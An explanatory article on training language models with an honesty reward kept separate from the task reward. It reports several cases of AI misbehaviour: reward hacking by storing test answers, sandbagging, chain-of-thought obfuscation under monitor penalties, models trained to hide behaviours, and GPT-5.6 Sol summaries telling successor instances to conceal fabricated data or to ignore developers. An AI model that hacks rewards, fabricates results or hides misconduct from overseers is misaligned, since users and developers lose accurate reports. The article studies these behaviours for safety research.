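# Grading a language model's honesty separately from its task performance

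## What do reward, honesty and admission mean in training a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it partly by scoring what it writes, and these scores are called rewards. Over many rounds, the model learns to write text that scores well. If it loses reward whenever its misconduct is detected, it can therefore learn to hide the misconduct.

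One proposed remedy is to grade honesty separately. The model first gives the answer the user asked for, then writes a report on its own conduct. The answer receives a task reward, and the report receives an honesty reward that depends only on its truthfulness. Nothing in the report changes the answer's score. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presented a version of this idea in which the report is called a "confession".

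### How rewards change a model

A language model gains most of its knowledge early in training, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) summarizes the kind used to train today's reasoning models as a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct answers, and repeat with the same questions.

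For example, a prompt might ask a coding agent, a language model that can read files, write code and run it, for a function that returns the shortest route between any two stations on a railway map. The agent can see ten tests, each of which gives a pair of stations and the right route between them. It attempts the prompt eight times during training, and the attempts differ because the model chooses each token partly at random. A program then runs each function on the ten tests and assigns a reward. According to Lambert, a common rule gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in the high-scoring attempts more likely next time. Nobody shows the model a correct function, so it learns only which of its own attempts scored well.

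The update is less exotic than it sounds. In ordinary training on existing text, the algorithm makes each next token of that text a little likelier. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the reinforcement-learning update as the same calculation with one change: the text is now the model's own response, and the response counts in proportion to its reward. One widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, replaces the raw reward with a comparison inside the group of attempts:

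weight of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

An attempt that scores above the average gets a positive weight and becomes more likely, while one that scores below it gets a negative weight and becomes less likely. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from that prompt.

Tests can score code but not a letter or a summary, so for these developers use a judge, a model that reads an output and assigns its reward. Developers train some judges on human comparisons of responses, while others are general-purpose language models with written grading instructions. A model's report on its own conduct is also prose, so it needs a judge too.

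Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a hard problem it can run to thousands of tokens. The ten tests in the example check only the finished function, so a model earns the same reward whether its chain of thought works out a general method or a trick, as long as the function passes.

Separate grading also depends on being able to apply a reward to only part of a text. This is possible because the training update is a sum over tokens, and different tokens in a response can carry different weights. Most methods weight them all equally, as Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. If an agent calls a tool with correct arguments but leaves out a required formatting tag, the penalty for the missing tag then falls on the arguments as well. Their method estimates which tokens each reward concerns and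 shifts most of that reward's weight to them. On a set of tasks that required database queries, a model with seven billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 73.2% with this method, compared with 71.6% with an otherwise similar method that spread each reward evenly. The gain is modest, but it shows that targeting rewards at particular tokens is practical.

Rewards can also be divided more strictly, by applying each one only to certain tokens. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports an attempt to give one reward only to the tokens of the final answer and another only to the tokens of the reasoning. Neither this nor any of the other schemes the researchers tried for rewarding reasoning helped the models learn. The difficulty was in deciding what counts as a good reasoning step, which varied greatly from task to task, not in applying the two rewards to separate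 tokens. OpenAI also separates rewards this way, applying its judge's score for the confession only to the confession's tokens.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the grading, without doing what the developers intended. Suppose the railway problem is usually too hard for the coding agent. In six of its eight attempts, the agent tries to write a general route-finder and fails at least one test. In the other two, it writes a function that stores the answers for the ten tested pairs of stations and returns a meaningless default for every other pair. Those two attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, and the formula above gives the two hacks a weight of about +1.6 and the six genuine attempts about −0.5. The update therefore makes the agent more likely to store answers and less likely to make a genuine attempt, even though nobody told it to cheat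 and whether or not it had a motive to.

Researchers who study coding agents have several names for this behaviour. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls it visible-test overfitting and lists signs of it in code, such as branches that depend on sample inputs, expected strings or the names of test files. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines a hack as code meant to pass the tests by some means other than a correct general implementation. In that study, some of the test files required two different outputs for the same input, so no honest function could pass. The researchers then had a language model label each of the 166 edits that agents had made in 42 hacked runs.

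The score alone does not reveal a hack of this kind. To detect it, *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent they exist. A function built from stored answers will pass the visible cases but should fail the hidden ones. The agent can also edit the test files to get a passing score without solving the problem.

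Lambert connects such failures with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He writes that models are fairly robust to this problem when a checking program supplies the reward instead of a learned judge. That may well hold for mathematics with a single right answer, but it seems too strong a claim for coding agents, since ten tests check only a sample of what the function should do, and the agent can read them.

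An agent can hack the tests and tell the user so, or do honest work and then describe it falsely, so hacking and misreporting need to be judged separately. *FrogNano* (2026), a project to train a small coding agent, does this in its detection rules. A narrow fix that special-cases the tests can count as a reward hack. If the agent's final message says the tests pass but the record contains no passing run, the project reports that in a separate category and does not count it as hacking.

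### Honesty and accuracy

A statement is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. People often confuse the two when they evaluate language models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives them separate formal definitions. A model lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the reader to accept the statement as true, so a model with true beliefs can still lie. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, even if it states that belief honestly.

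This is only useful if someone can find out what B is. Ren and colleagues treat a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. They first put the model in a situation that favours a falsehood and record what it states. Then they remove the pressure and ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If these later answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief on the point and do not count it as lying, whatever it said under pressure. If the answers agree, they compare the belief with the earlier statement. Among 27 models released up to early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but scored lower on honesty (a correlation of −0.60). The second figure may not hold for newer models, but it is still good evidence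 that a model can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, use a looser definition. They count any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, whether or not it is meant to mislead. If a user asks for a wrong answer about the capital of France and the model replies "Toronto", that counts as a lie, although it deceives nobody. A slip also counts if the model generally has the right fact. A genuine error does not count, so if the model names Toronto consistently, in all sorts of contexts, it is not lying, because that is what it believes. They draw the line here because lies in this sense are exactly the false statements that one could in principle detect with access to the model alone, without knowing more about the subject than the model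 does. The definition suits a report on the model's own conduct for the same reason, and the judge doesn't need to establish an intention.

Belief is still the hardest part of both definitions to pin down, because a model may give different answers in different contexts without either being its real view. Sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, illustrates the problem. A test can give a model a motive to sandbag. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions an evaluation in which the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. Wang and colleagues produced a similar behaviour artificially by training one of Anthropic's Claude models to solve mathematics problems as well as a stronger model when the prompt contained a password, and only as well as a weaker model when it did not.

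To test whether the wrong answers were lies, the researchers had this model continue the conversation in the user's place, without the password. It described the wrong solutions as wrong 77% of the time, but it also described correct solutions as wrong 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that the model generally recognises its false answers as false. They call their evidence significant but not definitive, which seems about right.

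We can apply these definitions to what the coding agent might tell the user about its railway function. Suppose it has stored the ten answers, and its chain of thought records that it gave up on a general method. If it then writes that the function finds the shortest route between any two stations, it lies. If it writes only that all ten tests pass, the statement is true but omits that the answers are stored, which the user would want to know. Neither definition covers this omission, and Ren and colleagues deliberately measure only explicit falsehoods, not withheld truths. The agent would be making an admission if it said that the function holds stored answers for the ten tested pairs and will fail on the rest.

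Suppose instead that the agent writes a real route-finder with a bug that none of the ten tests triggers, and tells the user that it works for every pair of stations. This statement is an honest mistake, even though it is word for word the same as the lie and just as false. The two differ only in what the agent had grounds to believe, so a judge who sees only the final sentence cannot tell them apart.

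### The four outcomes of a self-report

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an agent misbehaved and whether its report admits misbehaviour. OpenAI labels them with terms from medical testing; a "positive" is a report that admits misbehaviour.

| | The report admits a hack | The report admits nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent stored the ten answers** | True positive | False negative |
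| **The agent wrote a real route-finder** | False positive | True negative |

Two of the four are errors. In a false negative, the model misbehaved but did not report it. In a false positive, or false confession, the model admitted to something it did not do. A false negative leaves bad code in use, and frequent false confessions lead developers to stop reading the reports.

The table sorts reports by whether they are true, which is different from whether they are honest. If the request asks for every way in which the answer fell short, the agent with the undetected bug will produce a false negative without lying. A report that admits nothing about the stored answers is also a false negative, even if every sentence in it is correct and the omission doesn't meet the definitions of a lie.

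Using two columns is also a simplification. Barak and colleagues compared confessions using five grades: the model names the bad behaviour as the reason it failed an objective, mentions the behaviour elsewhere, claims to be unsure about it, omits it, or flatly denies it. An agent that notes, near the end, that its function "may not generalise to all station pairs" has given the user only some of the information they need.

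Models can make such admissions without special training. Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, whether it had lied in answers it gave under pressure, using a follow-up designed to remove that pressure. Its replies agreed with the researchers' classification of the original answers in 83.6% of cases. But no training score depended on those replies. The coding agent, by contrast, is being trained, and it already has a reward of 1 for its ten stored routes when the request for a report arrives. Does admitting the hack reduce that reward, and does the admission receive any reward of its own?

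## Why can penalising misbehaviour teach a model to conceal it?

The simplest arrangement is a combined reward, a single score in which admitting misbehaviour earns nothing itself and can lower the mark for the task. If the agent reports that the function holds stored answers, the developers mark the work down. This seems fair because the work was bad, but training favours any behaviour that avoids the low mark, and an agent can avoid it either by not hacking or by hacking without being found out.

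### A combined reward in numbers

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements from a real training run. Suppose that a hack scores 1 if nobody detects it, and −1 if the developers detect it or the agent admits it. The railway problem is hard, so an honest attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, which gives honest work an average of 0.1. Suppose also that the developers' checks catch 30% of the hacks that the agent denies. The average score for hacking and denying is then

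0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Hacking and admitting scores −1 every time. Denial is the best policy and admission the worst.

Punishing hacks harder makes honest work the better option only while the checks catch enough of them. Suppose a detected or admitted hack scores −5. If the checks catch 30% of denied hacks, denial averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, and honest work scores higher. If they catch only 10%, denial averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, the same as before the developers raised the penalty.

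| | Penalty 1, detection 30% | Penalty 5, detection 30% | Penalty 5, detection 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hack and deny** | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Hack and admit** | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| **Work honestly** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Admission comes last in every column, and a little algebra shows why. Write p for the chance of detection and L for the size of the penalty. Denial averages (1 − p) − pL, while admission scores −L. The difference between them is

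(1 − p) × (1 + L)

This is positive unless detection is certain, and it grows with L. Denial beats admission by 1.4 points in the first column, 4.2 in the second and 5.4 in the third. A larger penalty can therefore deter hacking, but it never makes admission the better choice as long as an admitted hack is penalised as heavily as a detected one. A larger penalty also gives an agent that has already hacked more reason to deny it.

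Deterrence also requires larger penalties when detection is poor. With 10% detection, the penalty has to exceed 8 before honest work scores higher on average than denial, and with 1% detection it has to exceed 89. Penalties that large do damage if the checks ever flag honest work by mistake. Even a penalty of 5 brings the average score for honest work down to about zero if 2% of honest attempts are wrongly flagged, and the agent would then do as well by handing in nothing.

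The training update compares attempts, which has the same effect even if the agent never works any of this out. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts under the original penalty of 1. Three are honest failures, two are hacks it admits, and three are hacks it denies, one of which the developers catch. Under the group comparison described earlier, each undetected hack gets a weight of about +1.3, each honest failure about +0.15, and each admitted or detected hack about −1.0. The update therefore makes denial more likely and admission less likely. It also makes attempts like the two that escaped detection more likely, and attempts like the denied hack that was caught less likely. If the two that escaped had a better-disguised table of answers or a more confident description, the agent also gets better at disguising the table or sounding confident.

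This depends on the agent denying some of its hacks. If it admitted all of them, every hack would score −1, there would be no denials to reinforce, and the update would discourage hacking. The result therefore depends a good deal on how far a model strays from honest behaviour during training.

### When the detector becomes part of the training

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried a penalty of this kind on a reasoning model that cheated on coding tasks. The model often stated its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, which a second model monitored. The researchers then trained the reasoning model with a penalty for reasoning that the monitor flagged. The flagged reasoning largely disappeared, but much of the cheating continued, and the chain of thought no longer revealed it.

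A chain of thought is not a report to the user, but it served as an admission as long as it disclosed the hacks, and the penalty applied to it directly. (Training can also change parts of the output that nobody graded, which is called spillover.) The model could avoid the penalty by not hacking or by not revealing the hacks in its chain of thought, and training mostly taught it not to reveal them.

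Penalties do not always lead to concealment. In *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, used lie detectors in training and found that the same kind of training could produce either honesty or evasion. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Such classifiers can pick out 95–99% of deceptive responses, including some that a human reviewer would miss.

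The researchers built 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contained some facts, a user's question, and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicted the facts. They trained lie detectors on 5% of the pairs and used them to sort the rest. They then simulated human raters who preferred an undetected lie to the truthful answer 73% of the time, but preferred the truthful answer to a detected lie 88% of the time. Finally, they trained several models from Meta's Llama 3 family on these preferences, while varying the share of lies that the detectors caught.

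The detection rate was one of three conditions that decided the outcome. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. When it caught 60–70%, models trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization lied more than 85% of the time.

The training method also mattered. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model can discover, through its own attempts, lies that the detector misses. Direct Preference Optimization trains the model on a fixed set of ranked pairs, so it explores much less. No model trained this way lied in more than 65% of its responses, and on average these models lied half as often as those trained with the first method.

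The remaining condition was how strongly training kept the model close to its original version. Developers often do this with KL regularization, which adds a term to the training objective that penalises a model for drifting from the original's output probabilities. The original model here was honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, raising the strength of this term from 0 to 0.5 cut the rate of lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. When the term was close to zero, the models settled on a minimal, repetitive pattern of response that let them lie undetected.

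A rough calculation from the raters' preferences makes the result at 60–70% detection more surprising. If a detector catches 65% of lies, an average lie beats the truthful answer only about a third of the time (0.35 × 0.73 + 0.65 × 0.12 ≈ 0.33), so training should have discouraged lying. Lying was still rewarded because a model in training can move towards the lies that the detector misses. The FAR.AI researchers report that models which still lied almost always did so without triggering the detector. The worked example above favours the developers by fixing the chance of detection at 30% or 10%, when in practice training can lower it.

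*Avoiding AI Deception* recommends using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, along with Direct Preference Optimization and a meaningful amount of KL regularization. The paper provides real evidence that punishing lies can work, but it is hard to know whether one has met these conditions. The researchers had a label for every lie, so they could count the ones the detector missed. Developers who train a coding agent on real tasks have no such labels, so they can't count the hacks they miss.

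### How often models lie, and how well

Not every model lies when it has a reason to. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) reports a test of 18 models as customer-service agents whose employer would gain from a lie. For example, a customer might be owed a refund to their card, while the agent has a private instruction that presses it to keep the money in the company but doesn't mention lying. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the same model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases in which it answered correctly, so a false denial was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

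Across all the models, the agents lied in about a quarter of these cases. In control conversations without the conflicting incentive, no model with published control figures lied more than 2.1% of the time. But the rate under the incentive varied widely between models, so an incentive to lie is not enough by itself to make a model lie. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied under the incentive, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases.

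The incentive in this test came from the prompt rather than a training penalty, so the test bears only indirectly on the combined reward. The researchers varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent, and distrustful customers checked more of its claims. Among the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers caught about 72% of lies and trusting customers about 32%, but the agents lied to both at nearly the same rate, around 38%. The agents had no access to the customer's level of trust, and no conversation changed their parameters. Detection can discourage lying only if its consequences feed back to the model, as they do with a training penalty.

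The researchers also ran a small training experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. In one version, they collected many of its conversations, kept those in which the customer got what was owed, and trained the model to imitate them. Its rate of lying under the incentive fell from 51% to 40%. Training it in the same way on conversations that ended as the company preferred left the rate at 52%, with no clear change. This is some evidence against the idea that rewarding the results of deception will reliably increase it, but it is weak because only 10% of the model's original conversations ended as the company preferred, which left few examples to learn from. A short run of reinforcement learning changed little in either direction.

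When the researchers selected training conversations by whether a judge had labelled them as lies, the frequency of lying under the incentive did not clearly change, but lies in the control conversations succeeded more often. Their success rate rose from 41% to 77% after training on deceptive examples, and to 76% after training on honest ones. Because both kinds of training had about the same effect, the researchers attribute it to fine-tuning on this kind of dialogue and not to what the reward favoured. The result is uncertain, with an interval of 11 to 63 percentage points for the rise to 77%, but it suggests that a developer who tracks only how often a model lies could miss a change in the success rate of its lies.

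Training can also stop a model from admitting a behaviour without removing the behaviour, and researchers have done this on purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) wanted realistic models for people who audit AI systems to practise on. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret loyalty to a country. When asked, the models often readily admitted these behaviours, just as models often admit hacks. This made them poor stand-ins for a model that conceals its aims, so the researchers trained them not to admit the behaviours.

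The researchers first used an automated system to write prompts designed to make a model admit its hidden behaviour. Whenever a prompt succeeded, another model rewrote the response to remove whatever gave the behaviour away. The researchers trained some models to imitate these rewritten responses. They trained others with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses both good and bad examples, with the rewritten responses as the good ones and the original admissions as the bad ones. Both kinds of training made admissions far rarer on prompts the models had not seen before, and penalising the admissions worked better than imitation alone. All of the models still showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the model they started from.

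The concealment made the models harder to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated investigator that questioned each model and then guessed its hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. But such tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and were then penalised for admitting it.

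*AuditBench* supports only limited conclusions about reward hacking, because the researchers deliberately preserved the hidden behaviour by continuing to train the models on examples of it while penalising admissions. A developer who penalises an admitted hack is trying to reduce hacking, and may partly succeed. *AuditBench* does show that training against admission can stop a model from admitting a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

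### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A milder version of the same problem can arise without misconduct. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models make confident false statements partly because grading rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". Most of the widely used benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has no idea of someone's birthday, a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses will score higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

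A guess of this kind may not be a lie, because under Ren and colleagues' test, a model that gives a different birthday each time has no belief to contradict. But the guess still misleads the user about how much the model knows, and the grader has rewarded it.

Kalai and colleagues propose to take points off for wrong answers while leaving "I don't know" at zero. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a chance c of being right, a guess averages

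c − (1 − c) × k

which is above zero only when c is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 3, only if it is more than 75% likely.

Here, unlike in the hacking example, a larger penalty does encourage admission, because the two admissions are scored differently. "I don't know" scores 0 however large the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model can avoid the penalty by being honest. Under the combined reward, an admitted hack scores the same as a detected one. A penalty trains a model out of admitting failures when the grader treats the admission as if it were the failure.

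### Notes to later instances

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, introduced a procedure for disclosing misalignment, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The most relevant report describes a case of concealment that arose while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol with reinforcement learning.

An agent on a long task can fill up its context, the amount of text it can work with at once. It then writes a compaction summary, which condenses the conversation and tool results so that a later instance of the model can continue the task. Some of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents added instructions to these summaries about what to withhold from the user.

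Infobae's *OpenAI descubre que sus modelos de IA dejaban notas a sus sucesores* (2026) describes two examples. One agent, preparing a financial workbook, could not find the historical data the user had asked for. It proposed making up a tab of plausible figures for 2024, and told its successor to disclose this only if the user asked, and otherwise to reply with just a link to the file. Another agent had no internet access, so it was compiling a supplier directory from stored copies of documents. It noticed that the documents did not match the labels it was using, and wrote that the final version need not mention the mismatch unless this proved essential.

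Both notes call for silence rather than denial, and the one in the financial case allows an admission if asked. But in another of the six cases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, a model failed to find earnings figures for a California county, then invented them and presented them as facts from a legitimate source.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*, OpenAI suspects that misleading answers earned higher rewards during training, and that this encouraged the model to carry its deception from one context to the next. Higher rewards for misleading answers are what the arithmetic above would lead us to expect if the grader could not see that the data were invented. The training run ended on 30 May, but a monitoring system detected the notes only on 9 July.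 GPT-5.6 Sol also had other misbehaviour to conceal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by it at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

Even so, single incidents don't show how often the behaviour occurs or what causes it. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* notes that OpenAI itself warned against using the cases to judge how frequent the behaviour is. OpenAI's monitoring found the concealment notes in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. These figures count only the notes that the monitoring caught, and they come from training rather than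 ordinary use. The lower figure for Astra could mean that its agents hid less, or that they hid things in ways the monitoring missed.

The explanation from reward is plausible but untested. Testing it would mean repeating the training with a grader that did not favour misleading answers and seeing whether the notes still appeared. Another case reported by OpenAI is a reason for caution. An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote strange instructions into 27 of its summaries, including one telling the next instance to ignore the developers' messages. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found no obvious gain in reward that would explain them.

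## How can honesty be graded apart from the task?

Grading honesty separately removes the penalty that a combined reward gives a model for admitting misbehaviour. Barak and colleagues compare separate grading to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. The model receives a reward for the tip and keeps any reward it got by misbehaving, unlike a caller to a real tip line.

### The procedure

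Applied to the railway problem, OpenAI's procedure would run as follows:

1. The agent hands in a function that stores the ten tested routes.
2. The function passes the tests and earns a task reward of 1.
3. A system message asks the agent for a confession.
4. The agent writes the confession, and a judge gives it an honesty reward.
5. The training update applies the task reward to the answer and the honesty reward to the confession.

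The agent keeps its task reward of 1 whether it admits the stored routes or denies them.

A system message is an instruction from the developer or the company running the model, sent separately from the user's messages. The separation matters once a model with this training is in public use, because a user could imitate the request for a confession to extract secrets. One reader of the post by Barak and colleagues reported doing something similar to more than 20 models in a competition for breaking safeguards. His messages mimicked a system prompt and asked the model to write down what it was hiding from the user. In their replies to readers, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that developers would have to train models to accept such requests only from the system message. They added that a confession generally needn't contain the restricted information, but should disclose that the model refused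 a request, and why.

### What a confession contains

OpenAI asks for three things in a confession, and the judge scores each by a different standard.

| Part | What the model writes | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Objectives** | Every explicit or implicit instruction, constraint and goal that the answer should have met | Whether the list is complete |
| **Analysis of compliance** | Whether the answer met each objective, with reasons | Whether the analysis is accurate |
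| **Uncertainties** | Ambiguities and difficult judgement calls | Whether the model covers them |

The list of objectives must be complete, because an agent that could choose its own objectives might list only "pass the ten tests" and truthfully report success. A complete list also includes the unstated goal that the function should work for any two stations, so the agent has to explain whether it does. The definitions of lying discussed earlier do not cover such omissions, so an honesty reward based on them alone would miss the easiest way to mislead the user.

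The section on uncertainties lets a model report a problem it cannot resolve. Barak and colleagues give the example of a case under a safety policy where it is unclear whether the model should refuse or comply. The judge may also be unable to determine the right choice, but it can still check whether the model disclosed the difficulty.

A confession's completeness is hard to score when the judge misses something. A reader objected that a model could confess a few minor faults but omit its tampering with a test, and a judge that had not detected the tampering might give the confession full marks. Barak and colleagues replied that they were shaping the reward to heavily penalize confessions that omit any tampering or judgement call, and that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computing time than the model it grades. Both measures should help, though the penalty applies only to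 omissions the judge detects.

### The chef's letter

OpenAI's published example comes from an experiment that deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the counts need to be exact, that this is hard to ensure by hand, and that it should approximate.

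The model then writes a letter about tennis and puts a number in brackets after each sentence, "(12)" or "(18)", as if it had counted the words. A judge that counts badly may accept these labels. (OpenAI translated the published text, so a count of its English words would not show whether the original met the limits.)

After the letter, a system message requests a confession. The model lists the description of the sport and the chef's first impressions as one objective, marks it as met and quotes phrases from the letter in support. It lists the sentence lengths as another objective and marks it as not met. It explains that it labelled the sentences with word counts, but that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words.

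With a combined reward, this explanation would show the judge where to deduct marks from the letter. Separate grading leaves the letter's score unchanged and gives the explanation an honesty reward for being accurate and supported by evidence.

OpenAI presents the example as a model admitting that it tried to trick the grader, which is a generous reading. The model admits that it missed the counts and added the labels, but it describes this as a failed attempt and does not acknowledge that the labels could mislead anyone. Even so, a developer who read the confession would know which constraint the letter broke and which sentence to check first.

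### What the judge needs to know

A ground-truth label is a definitive record, from outside the model, of whether it followed an instruction. Developers lack such labels for many real tasks. OpenAI points out that if developers had them, they could penalise violations directly and would not need a confession.

The judge assesses whether the model's account is convincing and whether the evidence supports it. If the agent reports that its function contains a table of ten routes and quotes the relevant lines, the judge can check those lines without having to find the flaw itself or know what a correct route-finder looks like. OpenAI assumes that a truthful account with evidence is generally easier to produce than an invented one that convinces the judge.

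Denials are harder for the judge to check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a similar imbalance in training models to review programs. If a model claims that a program has a bug and gives an input that triggers it, a test can confirm the claim. No test can confirm a claim that the program is correct, because a program that passes may still have other bugs. A confession that the agent stored ten routes resembles the first claim, and a confession that reports nothing wrong resembles the second. Checking the second kind can take as much work as checking the original answer, so the lack of labels is a much smaller problem for admissions than for denials.

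The judge also does not see the chain of thought, even though in the chef's letter it contained the clearest evidence that the model knew its counts might be wrong. Barak and colleagues left it out for two reasons. Showing it to the judge did not seem to help much, and they wanted confessions to remain useful if future models reason in a form that people cannot read. In that case, a judge that relied on the chain of thought would lose its evidence too.

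Because the judge needs no labels, OpenAI can train a model to confess on ordinary tasks. Other honesty training often uses honeypots, tasks designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, so that researchers know what an honest report should contain. A model trained this way might learn to confess only in situations that resemble such tests. OpenAI's researchers instead request confessions at random across all the environments they use for reinforcement learning. The model therefore finishes each task without knowing whether a request will follow. Barak and colleagues add that this lets the computing power used for confessions grow with the total used for reinforcement learning.

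### The update in symbols

OpenAI does not state the training algorithm in its two posts, so the version below is a standard one, for illustration. It builds on the group comparison described earlier.

Researchers call an attempt's weight in that comparison its advantage. Some, including Bottman and Oblomkov, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. With separate grading, each attempt has two advantages, one calculated from the group's task rewards and the other from the group's honesty rewards.

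Write log π(token) for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token, considering everything before it. For each attempt, the update then changes the parameters in the direction that increases

task advantage × (sum of log π over the answer's tokens) + honesty advantage × (sum of log π over the report's tokens)

In this version, the chain of thought that leads to the answer counts as part of the answer. Practical algorithms also limit how much a single update can change the model.

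The eight railway attempts described earlier include two successful hacks and six genuine failures. Suppose the agent admits one hack, earning an honesty reward of 0.95, and denies the other, earning 0.1. Its reports on the six genuine attempts are mostly accurate and earn 0.7 each.

| Attempt | Task advantage, for the answer's tokens | Honesty advantage, for the report's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Hack, admitted** | +1.6 | +1.2 |
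| **Hack, denied** | +1.6 | −2.3 |
| **Genuine failure** (each of six) | −0.5 | +0.2 |

Training makes the admission more likely and the denial less likely. It also reinforces both hacks equally, because the agent's report doesn't affect the task advantage. Separate grading does not by itself discourage hacking, and OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

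Researchers already use this kind of update to train models to state how confident they are in an answer. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the model state its confidence as a number before it answers, while *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has it do so afterwards. Both methods reward the answer for being correct and the confidence statement for matching the model's actual success rate, and apply each reward only to the tokens of the part it grades.

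Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also separate the rewards, but when training the answer they give more weight to attempts in which the stated confidence and the outcome disagree, such as a confident mistake. They report that this weighting improved accuracy in mathematics and coding. A similar rule for confessions would break OpenAI's guarantee, because an admission could then change how strongly training reinforced or discouraged the answer.

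### Why not add the two rewards?

Adding the honesty reward to the task reward and training the whole output on the total would be simpler and would still reward an admission, but it would also favour answers that are easy to report on. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a single reward for the whole output credits every token equally, so the honesty reward would train the answer too.

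Barak and colleagues describe a coding problem in which a hack has a 50% chance of fooling the grader and a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing. The average task reward is therefore 0.5 for the hack and 0.1 for the genuine solution. Suppose, for illustration, that the hack is easy to confess and its report receives an average honesty reward of 0.95. A genuine solution is harder to report on accurately because the agent may not know which bugs remain, so suppose that its report receives an average of 0.7.

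| | Task reward | Honesty reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hack** | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| **Honest work** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Hack's lead** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Adding the honesty reward to the task reward widens the hack's lead from 0.4 to 0.65. The extra 0.25 rewards the model for choosing a misdeed that is easy to confess. On an easier problem, it could even give the hack a higher total when honest work has the higher task reward. If the task reward were 0.5 for honest work and 0.4 for the hack, the totals would be 1.2 for honest work and 1.35 for the hack.

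Barak and colleagues expect that the more blatant and deliberate a model's misbehaviour is, the more easily the model can give convincing evidence of it. This helps when the honesty reward trains only the confession. If that reward also trained the answer, the model could earn the most for its worst misbehaviour.

Adding rewards is not always harmful, however. In a method called RLCR, which Fan and colleagues describe, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the error in its stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states exactly p, the average total is

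p − p × (1 − p) = p²
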